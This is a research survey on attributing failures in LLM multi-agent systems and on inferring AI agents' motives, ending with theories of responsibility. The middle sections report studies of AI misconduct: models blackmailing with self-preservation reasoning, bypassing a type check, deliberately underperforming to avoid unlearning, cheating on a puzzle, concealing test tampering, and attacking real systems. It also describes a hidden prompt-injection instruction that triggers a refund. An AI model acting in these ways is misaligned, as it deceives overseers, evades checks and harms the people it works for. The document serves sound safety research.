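The Who&When benchmark defined this problem in 2025. It contains 184 logs of runs in which a team of agents failed at a task, such as answering a question from the web. The solver must read a log and name the responsible agent and the decisive step, the earliest step whose correction would have led to success. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) report in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that 58 of the logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team, and 126 from teams that the CaptainAgent software assembled automatically. Experts agreed on the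 correct answers over several rounds.

The first methods simply asked a language model. It could read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it spotted the decisive one, or repeatedly choose which half of the log contained it. Shah gives the best step accuracy as about 14 per cent. Liao and colleagues list results for each part of the benchmark:

| Exact step found (%) | Hand-designed team | Automatic teams |
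|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.2 | 19.1 |
| Whole log at once | 5.2 | 15.9 |
| One step at a time | 6.9 | 17.8 |
| Choosing between halves | 6.9 | 16.6 |

On the automatic teams, choosing a step at random was more accurate than all three methods. Naming the agent was easier. A model that read the whole log named the right agent 60 per cent of the time on these teams, compared with 29 per cent for chance.

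These results are from 2025. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) reported 52.7 per cent on all 184 logs. The method still has a model judge the log. Other researchers replace a step with a better one and continue the run, or draw the step again from the agent's own policy.

### Judging the log

Better language models explain only part of the improvement. When Deng and colleagues repeated the original methods with three 2026 models, reading the whole log at once still found the exact step in 15 to 18 per cent of cases. Choosing between halves of the log improved more, to between 32 and 38 per cent.

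DeFA first has the model draw a graph of which steps used information from which earlier ones. The model then lists suspicious steps, traces where each error came from and what happened to it in later steps, and picks the step whose correction would most plausibly have made the run succeed. In one log, a web-browsing agent retrieves a film ranking at step 12, an assistant compares two rankings at step 16, and step 19 reports that five films appear in both, when the right answer is six. The ranking from step 12 correctly places *Demon Slayer* tenth, but the assistant counted the eleventh film instead, so DeFA picks step 16, which matches the experts' label.

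Liao and colleagues' system, EMFA, works backwards from the step at which the failure became visible and looks for loops in which agents keep repeating an approach that isn't working. It selects up to four candidate steps and uses a model to judge whether repairing each one would have prevented the failure. Its step accuracy is 32.8 per cent on the hand-designed team and 50.0 per cent on the automatic ones. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 29.3 and 52.0 per cent for an earlier system, CHIEF, though Liao and colleagues list the second figure as 45.6. Weighted by the number of logs, the figures from each system's own paper average about 45 per cent, so neither system is clearly better.

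*Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges often mistakenly blame agents that act late in a run, such as one that verifies results, because earlier errors first become visible in those agents' steps.

These figures measure agreement with the experts, who also relied on judgement and did not rerun the agents. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) that a label based on reading a finished log cannot distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. They cite a study in which agents often failed to verify results in successful runs too.

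That is a good reason to distrust a label such as "poor verification", but the argument is too sweeping. In the film example, we can work out that a correct comparison would have given six, since step 19 only reports the count. Reading the log is much less reliable when later agents would have reacted to the correction, because it does not show what they would have done.

### Replacing a step with a better one

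Researchers can also make the correction and check whether the run then succeeds. *AgenTracer* (2025) describes a procedure that starts at the beginning of a failed run, replaces one step at a time with a corrected version, and stops at the first replacement that turns failure into success. The researchers used the resulting labels, along with others from faults they had inserted, to train a small model to read logs. *AgenTracer* reports that this model outperformed much larger ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, by up to 18.18 per cent on Who&When. Liao and colleagues list its step accuracy as 20.7 per cent on the hand-designed team and 37.3 per cent on the automatic ones, and later judging methods have scored higher.

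Xia and colleagues object that changing one step also changes later prompts, tool results and coordination, so replay may not identify the same step every time. An agent that acts at random might also have succeeded on a second attempt without any correction.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, control for this with a placebo. Their agents work in the simulated back office of an online retailer, where they calculate refunds, handle product recalls and record damaged stock. A diagnosing model reads a failed run, chooses a step and proposes one replacement action. The software restores the state before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue, five times over. It then does the same with the agent's original action. The score is the difference:

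causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action

The software removes free text from the replacement, so the diagnosing model cannot simply tell the agent what to do next. On 62 failures, Grok 4.7 scored highest of 13 models, with a causal repair of 51.3 percentage points. The differences between models were too uncertain to rank them, and 5 of the failures were not repaired by any model.

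Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step as the cause of failure is correct 67 to 96 per cent of the time on existing test suites. A method can therefore score well against the labels without analysing what happened in the run. Canale and Soulis contrast this finding with the result that forcing a strong model to intervene at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points.

Canale and Soulis acknowledge that changing one step can repair a failed run even if the original mistake was at another step. For example, an agent might read an outdated refund policy at step 10 and use it to calculate a payment at step 30. Replacing step 29 with a search that finds the current policy could rescue the run, even if nothing was wrong with step 29.

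Another way to get reliable labels is to create the failures. *Who&When Pro* (2026) starts from successful runs, replays the beginning of each one exactly and then inserts a single error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps only errors that turn success into failure, which leaves 12,326 failed runs. DeFA found the exact step in 80.3 per cent of a sample of 300 runs. But the same language model found it in 69.7 per cent when simply asked to read the whole log, compared with 17.9 per cent on the original benchmark. The new runs are evidently much easier to diagnose. Some have several accepted answers, and an inserted error may stand out more than a natural one.

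Any method that continues a run from the middle also has to restore the earlier state correctly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this on 24 saved states of an environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Five restored copies of each state always behaved identically, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The snapshots had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed every difference. Comparing copies with each other is therefore not enough to confirm that the state was restored correctly. Canale and Soulis's software uses a better check, testing whether every recorded observation recurs exactly up to the point where the replacement takes effect.

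### Drawing a step again

To replace a step, someone has to decide what the agent should have done. Shah's Causal Agent Replay avoids this by resampling, which means drawing the step again from the same policy. It represents a run as a structural causal model:

s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y

Here aₖ is the agent's action at step k, drawn at random from π(· | sₖ), where π is the policy and sₖ is everything the agent receives before deciding. The tool's result is oₖ, and y is a score for the outcome between 0 and 1, which the user defines. The system allows five interventions at a step:

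| Intervention | What changes at step k |
|---|---|
| Resample | The action, drawn again from the same policy |
| Action | The action, set to a chosen one |
| Observation | The tool's result |
| Context | The history that the agent receives |
| Policy | The language model, from this step onwards |

After any of these changes, the agent makes all its later decisions again, so repeating the process many times gives a distribution of outcomes. To measure the effect of step k, the system keeps all earlier actions as they were, resamples step k, runs the agent to the end many times, and compares the rate of bad outcomes with the outcome of the actual run.

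The difficulty is that resampling a step also redraws every later one. In Shah's example, a customer service agent receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. To use invented figures, suppose that it decides to refund in 30 per cent of such cases and then always calls the tool.

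| Step resampled | Refund rate | Change from the actual run |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the order | 30% | −70 points |
| 2. Decide to refund | 30% | −70 points |
| 3. Call the refund tool | 100% | 0 |
| 4. Write the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

Looking up the order appears to matter as much as deciding to refund it, but only because the agent has to decide again after the lookup. Shah therefore uses a point-of-commitment rule, which selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval excluding zero. In this run, the rule correctly selects step 2.

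Who&When selects the earliest qualifying step and Shah's rule selects the latest, so they can disagree when an agent makes an error and then misses a chance to catch it. Whether they do can depend on the number of reruns. If the agent also checks each refund before paying it, and the check stops 5 per cent of improper refunds, resampling the check would occasionally prevent the failure. With 20 reruns we would expect only one success, too few to rule out a rate of zero, so Shah's rule would still select the decision. With 200 we would expect about ten, and the rule would select the check.

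Resampling also can't reveal a mistake that the agent makes every time, because drawing the step again produces the same mistake. Canale and Soulis selected failures of this kind. When the agents repeated their own first irreversible action and continued from there, they succeeded only 3.5 per cent of the time on average. Resampling the later steps would therefore rarely turn these failures into successes, although a better action often did. For such failures, one of Shah's other interventions would be more informative. If the hidden instruction made the agent issue a refund every time, resampling its decision would have no effect, but deleting the instruction from its context might.

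### When two steps fail together

In one of Shah's tests, the outcome is bad only if two particular steps both go wrong. Judging by the figures, each goes wrong with probability 0.3 when resampled, so resampling both lowers the failure rate from 1 to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The total effect to explain is therefore 0.91.

Resampling the first step also resamples the second, so its effect is 0.91. Resampling only the second step lowers the failure rate to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. The two effects add up to 1.61, far more than the total, because each includes failures that needed both errors.

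The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors, avoids this double-counting. We start with every step resampled, then restore the agent's actual steps one at a time. A step's share is how much restoring it raises the failure rate, averaged over all possible orders of restoring the steps.

| Steps fixed at their actual values | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.09 |
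| One of the two | 0.30 |
| Both | 1.00 |

Each of the two steps adds 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 if we fix it first and 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 if we fix it second. Its share is the average, 0.455, and the two shares add up to exactly 0.91. Shah's program estimates the shares from random orders and repeated runs. It gave 0.44 and 0.45 for these steps and about zero for a third, irrelevant step. The three estimates sum to 0.909.

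Shah tested the system only on two small synthetic models, where the right answers were known in advance. The results show that the calculations work when their assumptions hold, but not that they give sensible answers about real agents. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also point out that Shah proposes to report how often replayed actions match the originals but gives no figure. Computation is a further problem, because each extra step doubles the number of combinations that an exact calculation requires. Fixing a late action while redrawing earlier ones can also produce strange runs, such as one in which the agent refunds an order it never looked up.

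### Backups and redundant errors

A step can be an actual cause of an outcome even though resampling it doesn't change the outcome. This can happen through preemption within a single run, when one step causes an outcome that a later step would otherwise have caused. Suppose an agent wrongly sends a refund at its first step. At its second step, it checks whether the refund has gone out and would send it if not. In the actual run, the second step therefore does nothing. If we resample the first step, the customer still gets the refund from one step or the other. If we resample the second, the refund has already gone out. Both effects are zero, although the first step sent the refund.

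Overdetermination causes a different problem. For example, an agent might copy two wrong figures into a report when either one alone would make the report unacceptable. The table compares single-step effects with Shapley values for all three arrangements. As before, each step goes wrong with probability 0.3 when resampled, except that the backup always acts if needed.

| | Effect of first step | Effect of second step | Shapley, first | Shapley, second |
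|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors needed | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.455 | 0.455 |
| Either error enough | 0.49 | 0 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| Second step is a backup | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | −0.35 |

The point-of-commitment rule selects the second step when both errors are needed for the run to fail, the first when either is enough, and no step when the second step is a backup. But in the first two cases the steps differ only in their order, and their Shapley values are equal.

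In the backup case, the Shapley values also identify the right step. If we hold the second step fixed at doing nothing and resample the first, the refund rate falls to 0.3, which shows that the refund came from the first step. Halpern's 2015 definition of actual cause identifies preempting causes in the same way. The second step's value is negative because its inaction, taken alone, makes a refund less likely. The two values cancel out because the refund would have happened anyway. This method works only if the log contains the step at which the backup did nothing. If the backup is a separate agent that never took a turn, the log has no such step to hold fixed.

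Like the but-for test, Who&When's definition fails in the backup case. No single correction would have stopped the refund, so no step is decisive, yet the benchmark labels exactly one decisive step in every log. Who&When Pro largely avoids such cases because it inserts errors into runs that had succeeded, so the runs contained no other error sufficient for failure. High accuracy on Who&When Pro is therefore little evidence that a method can handle redundancy.

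### What a single decisive step assumes

More often, several steps qualify, since correcting any one of them would have saved the run. Liao et al. and Wang et al. both acknowledge this and follow the benchmark in choosing the earliest, which is a convention for breaking ties.

The convention also depends on how good a correction is allowed to be. If the first step could be replaced with a perfect plan, including instructions for every later step, the agent might succeed at almost any task, and the first step would be decisive in almost every failure. Deng and colleagues avoid this by requiring the decisive step to be an error, so annotators need a shared standard for what counts as one.

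*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that experts often disagree about which steps contributed to a failure. Three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to failure in 289 logs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2 per cent, two marked 27.8 per cent, and just one marked 56.1 per cent. In an example from the paper, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another thinks it acceptable to start by writing code. The two could agree about everything the agents did, and about what would have happened had the agents acted differently, and still name different steps because they judge the agents by different standards.

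This disagreement is not quite evidence against Who&When's labels, because the experts could mark as many steps as they liked and some may have been stricter than others. As *CatchBench* (2026) notes, a run can contain other poor steps besides the decisive one. In and colleagues nevertheless attribute language models' low scores on Who&When to the benchmark's assumptions rather than the models' limitations. Their results only partly support this. The best model scored 0.44 on logs from the hand-designed team, compared with 0.13 for random choice, on a scale where 1 means ranking the steps exactly as the experts did. DeFA's gains on Who&When itself also show that part of the shortfall came from how researchers used the models.

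A developer fixing an agent would learn more from a list of the steps whose correction helps, with the success rate after each correction, than from a single label naming the cause. The list would show when more than one repair is possible. If it were empty, the developer could look for backup causes or redundant errors.

Even a complete list would cover only runs that someone has classed as failures. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that refunds a customer who had only asked about a delayed parcel. No tool reports an error and the customer may be pleased, so a method that searches for the cause of a failure has no failure to explain. Qian and colleagues instead reveal the run to the model piece by piece and measure how much each piece raises the probability of the refund. In this example, they trace the refund to the agent's memory of earlier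 refunds that had earned high ratings. Redundant causes are still a problem, because if two memories would each have been enough to prompt the refund, whichever the model receives first gets most of the credit.

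## Inferring why an agent acted from one action

Finding the step that caused a failure doesn't explain why the agent took it. Suppose a company catches its coding agent deleting the code that monitors it. The agent may only have been trying to make the program faster, as *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out, or it may have been trying to escape monitoring, and the deletion would look the same either way. In the first case, a filter that holds back destructive commands until a person approves them would be enough to prevent a repeat. But an agent trying to escape monitoring would look for a way round the filter, so the company would need stronger and more expensive safeguards.

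The essay calls a harmful action a mistake if the AI system did not realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if it knowingly violated the user's intent. Misreading an instruction leads to a mistake. Taking a shortcut to avoid work could be either, depending on whether the agent recognised that the user would object.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but a stated reason can justify an action without having caused it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) uses the philosopher Donald Davidson's distinction between a reason that merely rationalises an action and the reason for which someone performs it. Only the second has to be a cause of the action, so one way to test a stated reason is to remove it and see whether the model still acts the same way.

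### Removing a stated reason

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) ran this test on blackmail. A model plays Alex, an assistant with access to a company's email. The emails reveal that an executive called Kyle is having an affair and will wipe Alex at 5 p.m. The prompt includes the instruction whose removal sharply reduced blackmail in Hopman and colleagues' experiment. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, so the results may not describe current Claude models, but the method applies to any model that reasons in writing.

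The researchers collected 20 reasoning traces that ended in blackmail from each of four openly available reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1. They sorted the sentences into six kinds, such as identifying leverage, planning and self-preservation (for example, "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations"). For every sentence, they had the model continue from the text before it 100 times, and a language model sorted the outcomes into six classes, from explicit blackmail to acceptance.

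They then compared the outcomes with and without the sentence:

importance = D(outcomes with a different sentence ‖ outcomes with the original sentence)

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all outcomes, where p is an outcome's probability in the first distribution and q its probability in the second. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. With only two outcomes, if changing a sentence reduced the probability of blackmail from 50 to 25 per cent, the divergence would be about 0.13 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). A fall from 50 to 46 per cent would give only about 0.003.

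The replacement must differ in meaning from the original, because a model that resamples a sentence often writes the same thing in other words. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) introduced this filter in a study of mathematical reasoning. The study found that sentences stating plans or doubts affected the final answer more than sentences carrying out calculations, whose content earlier sentences had often already determined.

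### When a removed idea returns

On this measure, all six kinds of sentence seemed about equally important for blackmail. The measure has a weakness, though, because a model may restate a removed idea a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled repeatedly, removing the idea each time it came back. They define a sentence's resilience as the number of removals needed before its idea stops returning. A second measure, counterfactual++ importance, uses only continuations in which the idea never appears.

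Self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four removals. Their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. With two outcomes near 50 per cent, that would be a shift of two to four percentage points, which chance alone could produce between two sets of 100 continuations. Planning sentences, such as a proposal to email Kyle and threaten to expose the affair, were harder to remove and had larger effects. Macar and colleagues suggest that the self-preservation sentences are mostly rationalisations, and that the decision to blackmail comes from noticing leverage and forming a plan.

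Resilience addresses a form of preemption within the agent's reasoning. Suppose a model writes its plan in the tenth sentence, but would have written it in the twentieth if the tenth had been different. Replacing the tenth sentence then leaves the rate of blackmail unchanged, as with the shop's backup agent. Counterfactual++ importance avoids this by considering only cases in which the plan doesn't appear later either. If the original trace contained the plan only once, this resembles Halpern's 2015 definition, which can hold the later statement absent, as it actually was. If the trace repeated the plan, the measure removes every statement of it, so it measures their joint effect, not the effect of the tenth sentence alone.

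The large effect of planning sentences is partly a result of how it is measured, because a model that never writes anything resembling a plan to threaten Kyle is unlikely to threaten him, whatever its motives. The small effect of self-preservation sentences is more surprising, but removing those sentences does not remove the motive, because the emails about the wipe are still in the prompt and a model could respond to them without writing that it wants to survive.

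Another experiment in the paper shows that a cause can affect a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. The researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They chose 40 reasoning traces in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the hint, and added each trace, one sentence at a time, to a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they added, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual because the hint had slightly biased many steps of the reasoning.

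Macar and colleagues call their self-preservation result a null finding rather than definitive evidence. They still consider it informative because models often need to write down their goals when reasoning about a complicated situation. This argument is less convincing for blackmail, since the prompt already states the threat to Alex.

### Handwritten and resampled edits

Researchers can also insert a sentence to see whether it changes the outcome. In earlier studies, researchers often wrote the sentence themselves. Macar and colleagues compared this with resampling, in which the model generates many candidate sentences for that point and the researchers pick one with the desired meaning. The inserted sentences raised, for example, doubts, ethical concerns or alternative options, any of which might discourage blackmail.

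Sentences that were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in another context had little effect on the final outcome. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail entirely. The difference was smaller in the text immediately after the insertion, where handwritten sentences changed the model's plan in 65 per cent of blackmail cases and resampled ones in 67 per cent. However, handwritten sentences were about twice as likely to have no effect there (25 per cent compared with 11 per cent). They often fit poorly with the surrounding text, and the model ignores them or soon returns to its earlier plan.

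If an investigator inserts "I should consider whether this is ethical" into a trace and sees no change, they can't conclude that ethical considerations make no difference to the model, because it may have reacted to the awkward insertion instead of its meaning. The finding that self-preservation sentences had little effect is more credible because it held with both methods.

### Testing a motive by changing the task

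*Model Incrimination*, the 2026 paper that the essay on warning shots accompanies, tests motives mainly by changing the agent's situation. In six environments where models behave in concerning ways, the researchers read the models' reasoning to form hypotheses, then change the environment to test them. Nobody has an independent record of why a model acted, so the researchers look for separate experiments that support the same conclusion. They call this work model forensics.

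In one environment, the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic type check, which looks for a common kind of programming error, to a software library and then commit a small file. The library already contained many such errors, so the new check blocked the commit. In 13 per cent of runs, Kimi violated its instructions by getting round the check instead of fixing the errors. Its reasoning included remarks that fixing them would be a lot of work and claims that its approach was more proper than the user's.

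| Hypothesis | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi avoids effort | With fewer errors to fix, it bypasses the check less often | The rate fell smoothly |
| Kimi mistakenly thinks it should leave the errors alone | Asked about the case in the third person, it sometimes recommends leaving them | It never did |
| Kimi knows the developer would disapprove | After a bypass, it more often chooses a narrow review that would miss it | It never showed this pattern |

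The researchers conclude that Kimi really was avoiding work, and that they have no substantial evidence of misalignment.

The smooth fall is good evidence that the amount of work matters, but it doesn't fully establish why. An agent might think a small task doesn't justify changes throughout someone else's library, and that concern would also weaken as the number of errors fell. Kimi's third-person answers count against this explanation, but they may not reflect how it judged the matter while working.

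Aditya and Gerson gave Kimi K2 Thinking a puzzle in which it had to find a secret number using unreliable clues. It could cheat by reading the file that contained the number, and did so in 77 per cent of runs. When asked afterwards whether its own cheating was a legitimate solution, it said yes about 80 per cent of the time, but it never said yes when asked about the same action in the third person.

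Failing to find a cover-up is even weaker evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model knowingly breaking the rules would choose the narrow review one time in ten, and an innocent model never would. A single broad review then reduces the odds of intent by only a tenth. Repeating the test would reduce them further if the runs were independent. But Kimi might have recognised that it was being tested, failed to understand how the review worked, or been willing to take a shortcut but not to hide it. Any of these would lead it to choose the broad review every time, so repeating the test would not help. The researchers acknowledge all three possibilities.

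### Benign explanations and their limits

In another of Aditya and Gerson's cases, DeepSeek R1 took a maths test and found a document stating that models scoring above 50 per cent would undergo "unlearning" instead of deployment. It deliberately underperformed in 60.5 per cent of runs. This looks like self-protection, but its reasoning showed repeated confusion about whether the user wanted it to score below the threshold. The researchers edited the materials to make clear that this was not an instruction, but left the consequences in place. A model that wanted to avoid unlearning would still have had a reason to underperform, yet the rate fell to 4.2 per cent. For OpenAI's o3, the same approach reduced the rate from 31.6 per cent to zero.

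The essay describes how Kimi K2 Thinking, when asked to improve a prompt for solving maths problems, often copied material from the test problems into the prompt, which improves the score without improving the method. It stopped when the software required it to write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The essay attributes the behaviour to poor judgement, not deliberate cheating. That conclusion is less secure than the one about DeepSeek R1, because having to leave a record might also deter a model that knew it was cheating.

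Benign explanations can also be too generous. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests, apparently because they believed the targets were simulated. It later withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models said they believed. When separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 examined the tool results from one incident one at a time, they classed 79 per cent as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated the system as real for only about 1 per cent of its actions.

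Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested the same explanation for a separate incident, in which the model tried to insert malicious code into a real person's software project. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model was continuing from, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that this person was real and unconnected with the test. After about four additions, when asked, the model usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions.

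If the model had attacked because it believed the person was simulated, evidence against that belief should have made it attack less often. But the follow-up experiments really were simulated, so a model that noticed this would have been right to conclude that nobody was in danger, whatever the summary stated.

### From a disposition to one action

These investigations vary a task many times and measure how often a model acts in a certain way. They establish a disposition, which is a type-level claim. To explain a single action, an investigator has to go further. For one of Kimi's bypasses, the argument would be:

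1. Kimi bypasses the type check less often when there is less work to do.
2. So Kimi has a disposition to avoid effort.
3. In this run, Kimi bypassed the type check.
4. So in this run, Kimi bypassed the check to avoid effort.

The last step also requires the premise that this bypass came from the disposition and not from something peculiar to the run. A lazy employee can miss a meeting because their train was cancelled. Similarly, Kimi might have bypassed the check in this run because it misread an error message and concluded that the check was broken.

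The premise is safest when removing one factor almost eliminates the behaviour, as clarifying the instructions did for DeepSeek R1. The bounds on the probability of necessity imply that in at least 93 per cent of the runs where it underperformed, clear instructions would have prevented this. It is therefore reasonable to attribute the underperformance in any one of these runs to the confusing instructions, unless evidence from that run suggests otherwise.

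The premise is much less secure when several motives are present. Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors, and the model found that the company's technology was being used to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. It disclosed the problem in 65 per cent of runs. Removing the ethically troubling content reduced the rate to 35 per cent, so the content was necessary for at least 46 per cent of the disclosures and possibly all of them.

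One motive can also hide the effect of another. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden at first reduced the disclosure rate only slightly, from 65 to 59 per cent, but after the researchers had removed several other reasons to disclose, the same change reduced it from 19 to 3 per cent. This is the problem of redundant causes again, since in some runs either of two motives may have been enough on its own. The model's explanations gave little indication of which motives had the most effect. It cited protecting investors in every disclosure that the researchers checked and ethical concerns in 84 per cent, although removing the ethical content had the largest effect.

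A rate measured from a fresh start can also be a poor guide to a particular run. Kimi K2.5 cheated on the secret-number puzzle in only 6 of 99 runs. Researchers kept only the first paragraph of reasoning from one of those six runs and resampled the rest, and the model cheated in 25 of 29 continuations. That paragraph discussed the rules and limits of the task. Once the model had written it, cheating was the likely result, though an investigator who knew only the 6 per cent rate might dismiss the cheating as a fluke.

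An action can be unusual even for the situation the run has reached. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model recognised that it was attacking a real company and stopped. When Anthropic resampled from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of continuations. It never stopped when the company looked fictitious, so the evidence that the company was real made a difference, but the model would usually have carried on anyway. The original stop is therefore weak evidence of a disposition to avoid real harm.

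The best support for the premise would therefore come from the run itself. An investigator can restart the agent just before the action, with the same context it had then. This requires saved records, but not the random numbers needed for exact replay. If the action recurs often, and becomes rare when the investigator removes the suspected factor from that context, the disposition probably contributed to the action in this run. Starting from the run's own context also captures the influence of the agent's earlier actions. When Anthropic reminded Claude Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, the model stopped 90 per cent of the time if the reminder was the latest message, but only 40 per cent of the time if the model had taken three more turns after it.

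An agent's written reasoning can provide further support. In another of Aditya and Gerson's cases, DeepSeek R1 found a note in which an earlier copy of itself admitted tampering with a test to keep AI out of weapons. R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9 per cent of runs. Repeatedly resampling R1's reasoning to remove sentences about the earlier copy reduced this to 33 per cent. If such sentences appear in a particular run, and removing them from that run similarly makes concealment less likely, they are more than a rationalisation.

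None of this explains why Kimi bypassed the check in this run when it did not in the other 87 per cent of runs. The disposition to avoid effort was presumably present in those runs too. If all the runs started from the same input, the difference may be due only to random sampling, with no further motive behind it.

### Do language models have motives?

The essay raises the objection, which it credits mainly to Jack Lindsey, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, that a model may not be the fairly coherent agent that talk of motives assumes. One part of its network could produce an action while another part represents that action as wrong. Claude Mythos 5 behaved as such a divided system might when it kept attacking in circumstances where it would state that the attack was harmful. If a model is divided in this way, the question of what it "really" wanted may have no answer.

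The essay replies by defining a motive as a simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many contexts. It compares this with the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may attribute beliefs and desires to a system when doing so predicts what it does. Kimi avoids effort in this sense if the amount of work reliably predicts whether it takes shortcuts, whatever happens inside the network.

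Under this definition, we can test whether an agent has a motive, and the motive need not resemble a human one. DeepSeek R1 concealed the tampering far less often, in 7.4 per cent of runs, when the note came from a whistleblowing developer instead of an earlier copy of itself. Aditya and Gerson interpret this as a wish to be consistent with its past behaviour. For DeepSeek V3.2, the effect of who had tampered depended on the reason given, and Aditya and Gerson would have little confidence in predicting its response to a new combination of tamperer and reason. The model may have no simple motive in this setting, though its actions still have causes.

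The 12-factor study raises a similar difficulty. Because action efficacy mattered so little, Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that models may respond more to what stands out in the story than to consequences. If so, it could be a mistake to ask what the agent was trying to achieve with many of its actions, though the question of what in its context led to them would still have an answer.

The reply also has a drawback, because a motive defined as a pattern across many contexts is a type-level fact and cannot by itself set off a single action. Similarly, a glass's fragility helps explain why it broke only when combined with the blow that broke it. A tendency to avoid effort helps explain one of Kimi's bypasses only when combined with the errors that blocked that commit.

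## From causing an outcome to being responsible for it

An agent can cause an outcome without being to blame for it. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) gives the example of a doctor whose treatment kills a patient with high blood pressure. We might not blame the doctor if they did not know, and could not have been expected to know, that the treatment was dangerous for such patients. Causation is also all or nothing, so it does not distinguish an agent that approved a refund alone from one of a thousand that voted for it. Theories of responsibility therefore add a measure of how much an action mattered and a condition on what the agent knew or should have known.

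### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed the best-known measure. If an event is not a cause of the outcome, its degree of responsibility is 0. If it is a cause, the degree is

1 / (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the event by the but-for test.

Suppose the refund shop has seven AI agents vote on each large refund and pays if at least four vote yes. After a 4–3 vote, any of the four agents who voted yes could have stopped the payment by voting no, so N is 0. After a 7–0 vote, three agents would have to switch to no before any remaining yes vote was decisive, so N is 3.

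| Vote | Other changes needed | Degree for each yes vote |
|---|---|---|
| 4–3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5–2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 6–1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 7–0 | 3 | 1/4 |

These degrees add up to 4 after the closest vote and 1.75 after the unanimous one, so the shop could not use them directly as shares when dividing a loss among the agents' suppliers.

In the evening batch, where either of two commands was enough, each agent's degree of responsibility is 1/2. On Monday's order, where the payment system discarded agent B's command, B's degree is 0. Agent A's degree is 1 if we can hold fixed that the system did not execute B's command. If we reject that scenario as too abnormal, we must instead suppose that B sent nothing, and A's degree falls to 1/2.

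This way of counting relies on the imagined values that the 2005 Halpern–Pearl definition allows. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating incidents among AI agents, concludes that the measure does not apply under the 2015 definition. That seems too strong, because we can count the events in the joint cause instead. After a 7–0 vote, the smallest group that could have reversed the result has four members, which gives 1/4 again. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, use a similar formula, dividing 1 by the sum of the number of events in the cause and the number of facts held fixed. But their formula would give A 1/2 for Monday's order even if we accept the witness, because it counts the discarded command as a fact held fixed. A reported degree of responsibility therefore means little unless the investigator also states how it was counted.

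Halpern calls the measure "admittedly a naive definition". In one example, one voter controls 8 votes and another controls 3, and both support the winner. If each must cast all their votes for one candidate, the smaller voter is not a cause of the win. If they can split their votes, the smaller voter's degree of responsibility is 1/2, and it would still be 1/2 if they had one vote and the other voter had a thousand. Halpern considers giving voters different weights, or counting how many of the possible changes would make a vote decisive, but does not settle on either.

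The measure also assumes that each vote could change independently of the others. If the seven agents are copies of one language model with the same instructions, they will tend to make the same mistakes. After a unanimous yes vote, each agent would have a degree of responsibility of only 1/4, but the shop's choice of model would have a degree of 1 if a different model would have voted no.

### What the agent believed

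Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as its expected degree of responsibility, given what it believed before it acted. In Halpern's example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one rifle has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

Suppose agent A sends a command to the evening batch and believes there is an 80 per cent chance that B will send one too. A's degree of responsibility will be 1/2 if B does and 1 if B does not, so its degree of blame is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. Halpern notes that what someone should have believed may matter more in law than what they did believe. That standard is easier to apply to an AI agent, because an investigator can read the agent's context but cannot be sure what it believed.

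Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, sets three conditions for an agent to be responsible for an outcome:

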